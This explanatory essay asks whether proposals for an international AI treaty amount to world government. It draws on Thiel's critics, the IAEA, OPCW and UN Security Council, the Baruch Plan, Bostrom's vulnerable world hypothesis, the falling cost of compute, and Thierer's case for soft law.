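In *Why billionaire Peter Thiel is suddenly talking about the antichrist*, Aaron Rabinowitz, an ethicist who writes for the British magazine *The Skeptic*, describes Thiel's theory as "still just antisemitic conspiracy theories bubbling up as vague concerns about authoritarian overreach". He calls Thiel's concern "indistinguishable" from the one promoted by Alex Jones, an American broadcaster known for conspiracy theories. Rabinowitz does not quote an antisemitic remark by Thiel. The accusation rests on history, because people who feared a secret plan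 for world rule have often blamed Jews for it, and some still use "globalist" to mean Jews.

e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* refers to Thiel's "paranoid view of a single world government", and reports that Father Paolo Benanti, a former adviser to Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan for the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change". In The New Republic, the historian Robert Fuller warns that nobody compromises with an opponent they have cast as absolute evil. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, directs the accusation at Thiel, noting that he has extreme wealth, influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens.

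All of these writers are criticising Thiel, and they do not call everyone who worries about a powerful AI agency a conspiracy theorist. Supporters of a treaty have answered that worry without using the label. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that banning one more technology would not produce totalitarianism, "any more than nuclear arms treaties led to totalitarianism". It adds that the proposed ban would apply to governments as well as companies, so no state would be allowed to build superintelligence for itself.

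### Three questions for the existing organisations

The nuclear, chemical and maritime treaties each bind most of the world's states, and none of them has produced a world government. Readers can check this by comparing what the treaties' organisations can do to a state that refuses to cooperate. The comparison should include the Security Council because the other regimes depend on it for serious penalties.

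| Organisation | Can it bind a state without consent? | Has it forces of its own? | Can a state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | No, its inspections rest on agreements that each state signs | No | Yes |
| OPCW | No, it has authority only over members | No | Yes, by leaving the CWC |
| IMO | No, although foreign ports may apply its rules to a state's ships | No | Yes, after a year |
| Security Council | Yes, except for the five members with a veto | No, it relies on members' armies | The UN Charter has no procedure for leaving |

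A member of the NPT can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval. The CWC has nearly the same clause, with a notice period of 90 days. UNCLOS requires a year's notice but no reason.

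Leaving a treaty can still have consequences. After North Korea withdrew from the NPT and tested a nuclear bomb, the Security Council ordered it to retract its withdrawal, but North Korea ignored the order. If an AI treaty controlled chip sales, a country without a chip industry might have the legal right to withdraw but depend too heavily on imported chips to do so.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) points out that IAEA safeguards mainly concern states without nuclear weapons, so the agency has less power over the strongest states than its reputation suggests. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let inspectors into some civil plants, but their arsenals are outside the system. An American who objects to an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors would control the United States is therefore describing something the IAEA has never done.

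The Security Council comes closest to being a world government, because its decisions bind even the states that oppose them. In April 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Several governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for all other countries. The Council had also imposed disarmament on Iraq after the Gulf War, when Iraq was in little position to refuse.

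But the Security Council has no army. Under the Charter, members were supposed to place forces permanently at its disposal, but no country ever signed the necessary agreement. National armies lend the peacekeepers. The Charter's lack of an exit clause also matters less than it seems. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the UN, stayed away for about twenty months and then came back.

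The reply is therefore right about the existing treaties, though the Security Council can act rather like a government towards a weak state that has no friend with a veto. Iraq had more reason to complain about that than the United States, which can veto any Council decision it dislikes, including one to enforce an AI treaty against it.

However, we can infer little about a future AI agency from this reply. Part of the reason the older treaties did not become world governments is that states tolerated failures, such as North Korea getting the bomb. People who believe that a single forbidden AI system could kill everyone cannot be equally tolerant, so they need something stronger than those treaties. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as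 precedents. He also warns the audience not to conclude that the proposal is a "super normal thing".

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously considered giving an international body the kind of power that the critics fear, under the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan began with a committee of advisers to the US State Department. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

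The committee concluded that a ban policed by inspectors would fail. Countries would want reactors and enrichment plants for electricity, and an inspector would have to judge whether each one also had a military purpose. It proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research with small amounts of radioactive material.

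This made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could enrich uranium, any other enrichment plant would be illegal, so inspectors would have to find the plant but not prove intent. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and comparable plants on their own territory.

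President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all of them within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It expected to be outvoted in any body the UN set up, since most members were then friendly to Washington, and the American plan would have stopped Soviet bomb research while the United States still had bombs. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the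 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Security Council also had to agree to it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Authority would have had no army and would have governed only one subject. Within that subject, it would have had power over the strongest countries, a power no international inspectorate has had since. Some prominent people wanted to go further, including Albert Einstein, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that the secret of the bomb should go to a world government. Opponents of AI regulation therefore have a precedent for linking the control of a dangerous technology to world government, and the American government itself once proposed a much stronger scheme than anything Guterres has asked for.

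### An international monopoly on AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think that the idea behind the Baruch Plan deserves another look. They identify four arrangements that might control military AI:

- a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and stop others from getting it, as under the NPT;
- all countries accept limits on AI and intrusive checks;
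- one international organisation controls the most advanced AI, which they call an International Monopoly; or
- one country or company gets so far ahead that it dominates everyone else.

An international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system of limits, but it might reduce national sovereignty. The reason for the lighter monitoring is probably the one Lilienthal's committee gave. Inspectors enforcing limits have to look closely at permitted projects to make sure they stay within the rules, whereas under a monopoly any frontier project outside the organisation is a violation, and inspectors only need to discover that it exists. A government that mainly wants to keep foreigners out of its companies' laboratories might find this attractive, but those companies would no longer be allowed to do frontier work.

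The monopoly would also concentrate enormous power, so the charge of world government applies to it better than to any other AI proposal. An agency that only counts chips could be corrupt or incompetent without being able to rule anybody. An organisation that owned the only superintelligence could perhaps enforce whatever it wanted, and might therefore count as having forces of its own. Baruch's Authority would have produced bomb material, but it would not have had aircraft or soldiers to use it.

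Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim that governments would accept the organisation. Powerful states fear that a rival could cheat or capture it. The researchers found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

If AI is as powerful as Trump says, and whoever masters it first wins, a race could itself end with one government in charge of the world. This is the fourth possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, and they suggest it raises the gravest ethical concerns of the four. A treaty that kept several countries at roughly the same level might therefore protect national independence better than no treaty. American officials would presumably reply that American leadership would be benign, but China certainly doesn't want to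 depend on that, and other countries may not either.

### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Nick Bostrom, whom Peter Thiel has called a legionnaire of the Antichrist, published the best-known argument that safety could require something like world government. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

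In Bostrom's main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality fissile material is hard to make, but physics might have turned out otherwise. In that case, governments could not publish a warning without telling people how to do it. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people, and punishing them afterwards would be useless.

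Bostrom argues that civilisation could survive in that world only by leaving what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". It would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual before they acted, and global governance strong enough to make every country adopt such policing, since one country without it would endanger the rest. Bostrom illustrates how the policing might work with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour.

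Thiel is therefore right that Bostrom is interested in global governance. But Bostrom describes what would be necessary if somebody drew a black ball, and he does not recommend building the panopticon now. He acknowledges that the same surveillance could make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be a catastrophe. He concludes that the vulnerability, if it exists, is one reason in favour of such powers, and that other reasons could outweigh it.

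The argument applies to AI only if small groups can build or run a catastrophic system. As long as a frontier training run needs a building full of chips, governments can watch those buildings and leave everyone else alone. Supporters who say a treaty need not be oppressive and critics who say it would have to be disagree mainly about whether small groups can build or run such a system.

### What happens as the hardware shrinks

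Suppose that the smallest dangerous training run today takes 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the treaty proposals. An H100 at 40% of its top speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month, so the run would need about a million of them for that long. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year, the number of chips falls quickly:

| Years from now | H100s needed for a one-month run | Who could own them |
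|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | A few of the largest companies and governments |
| 3 | 36,000 | Cloud companies and well-funded AI developers |
| 6 | 1,300 | Many ordinary companies and universities |
| 9 | 50 | A small firm or a single laboratory |
| 12 | 2 | A wealthy hobbyist |

The starting figure is a guess, and the trend could slow. But the table leaves out improvements in chips, and someone willing to wait a year instead of a month would need far fewer chips. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would stop being strict enough after about ten years.

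In the first row, a treaty's inspectors would visit sites that already have security guards and their own power stations. By the fourth, they would be interested in a great many server rooms, each worth about $1.5 million. In the last row, governments would have to search homes or require every powerful computer to report on its owner. Uranium controls never led to this, because people who use nuclear electricity do not have the uranium, whereas anyone who buys an AI chip has the controlled item. The buyer can also switch the chip from a lawful task to a forbidden one without moving it.

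*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts part of this. It says that serious AI development on a consumer laptop might be possible in ten years if research continues. It argues that governments can prevent that by stopping progress in chips and algorithms now, and that the ban would then intrude on the average person no more than controls on nuclear weapons do.

This would work only if governments could control algorithms, which are harder to control than chips. An algorithm can fit on a page, and someone can think of one at home. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software resembles speech, so regulating it could conflict with the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would intrude less on most citizens than a search of their computers would, but they would limit what researchers may study and publish.

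Supporters can fairly say that delay makes the eventual choice worse. If the danger is real, a government that refuses to inspect a dozen data centres today may later want to inspect everyone's computer. A sceptic about the danger could reply that an agency with many employees and a falling threshold for inspection will always find a reason to lower it further. Both predictions are plausible, and a treaty could guard against the second by requiring a new ratification before inspectors enter anything smaller than a large data centre.

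The intrusion would probably come from national governments. Like the CWC, an AI treaty would depend on national laws and officials, because no international body has police. In the United States and China, for example, each government's own agents would search the server rooms. A withdrawal clause offers little reassurance to citizens with reason to distrust their own government, since only the government can use it. The danger is that a treaty could give many separate governments a good excuse for surveillance they already wanted, so "world government" is a misleading name for it.

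### Thierer's case against a worldwide regulator

Some critics oppose a global AI authority without suspecting its supporters of hidden motives. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, considers such an authority unwise and unlikely to work. He argues that bans and pauses are largely futile because no major power will promise to forgo advanced AI while its adversaries may be developing it, openly or in secret. Trying to enforce them could also increase other existential risks, including the risk of war.

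Thierer accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. As an alternative, though, he proposes constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, along with "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms that are not legally binding. Meanwhile, he argues, the United States should ensure it has the same capabilities as its adversaries.

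The point about war is the hardest to answer, at least for a treaty backed by threats to bomb data centres. The point about futility is weaker. Major powers agreed to give up chemical weapons, although they had better weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles while each suspected the other of cheating. But those limits came after years of competition, and neither country had to stop improving its technology.

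Soft law works for technical standards that everyone benefits from sharing, but it has a poor record where the incentives to break it are strong. It seems adequate if AI's dangers are mostly misuse and recoverable accidents, but better communication would not be enough if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence. Much of the disagreement between Thierer and the supporters of a treaty is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which arguments over world government can't settle.

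Many proposals for international rules fall between the two. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a mixture of institutions, some open to every country, some limited to like-minded ones, and others that include companies and civil society. Some rules would be binding and some voluntary. Such a mixture has no centre from which anyone could rule, but nobody is clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous project. Axios (2025) warns that if the United States stays out altogether, it might not be part of any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster.

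### Where the label fits

A claim about world government is conspiratorial when the people making it attribute a hidden plan to others who deny having one, treat those denials as worthless, and count every possible observation as support. Thiel's theory fits much of this description. In it, warnings about catastrophe are evidence because the Antichrist will rise by talking about Armageddon. Silence is also evidence, since Thiel writes that the fact that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist would once "have seemed a clear sign of his impending arrival". AI safety researchers can't rebut the theory by saying that they only want to prevent a disaster, because they are supposed to be unwitting participants. Lichtenberg objects that this closes the debate, which is a good reason to reject the theory as an argument about policy.

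Thiel's version is not quite a conspiracy theory in the usual sense, because most of the people in it are sincere and have no secret. Rabinowitz's article describes the underlying idea as "the simple fear that people with power are going to destroy freedom" while trying to improve the world, and dismisses it as paranoia. But governments have destroyed freedom in that way many times, and Rabinowitz does not ask whether an agency in charge of the world's AI chips could do the same. Critics also point out that regulation would cost Thiel money, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

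Trump's word "scheme" is conspiratorial to the extent that it implies secrecy. Guterres asked for oversight in public, from the same stage on the same morning, and MIRI published its draft. Kratsios's objection to centralised control and Thierer's case are not conspiratorial, and calling them that would be a way to avoid answering them.

The serious worry differs most clearly from Thiel's in that it can be tested against the text of a proposed treaty. A critic can point to the clause that covers half a million dollars' worth of chips, or the one that restricts research, and ask who would enforce it and what would stop the enforcers from going further. Supporters can answer by changing the clause. If a draft limited inspectors to large data centres, let members leave and gave the agency no AI of its own, a critic would need other evidence to keep calling it a world government.
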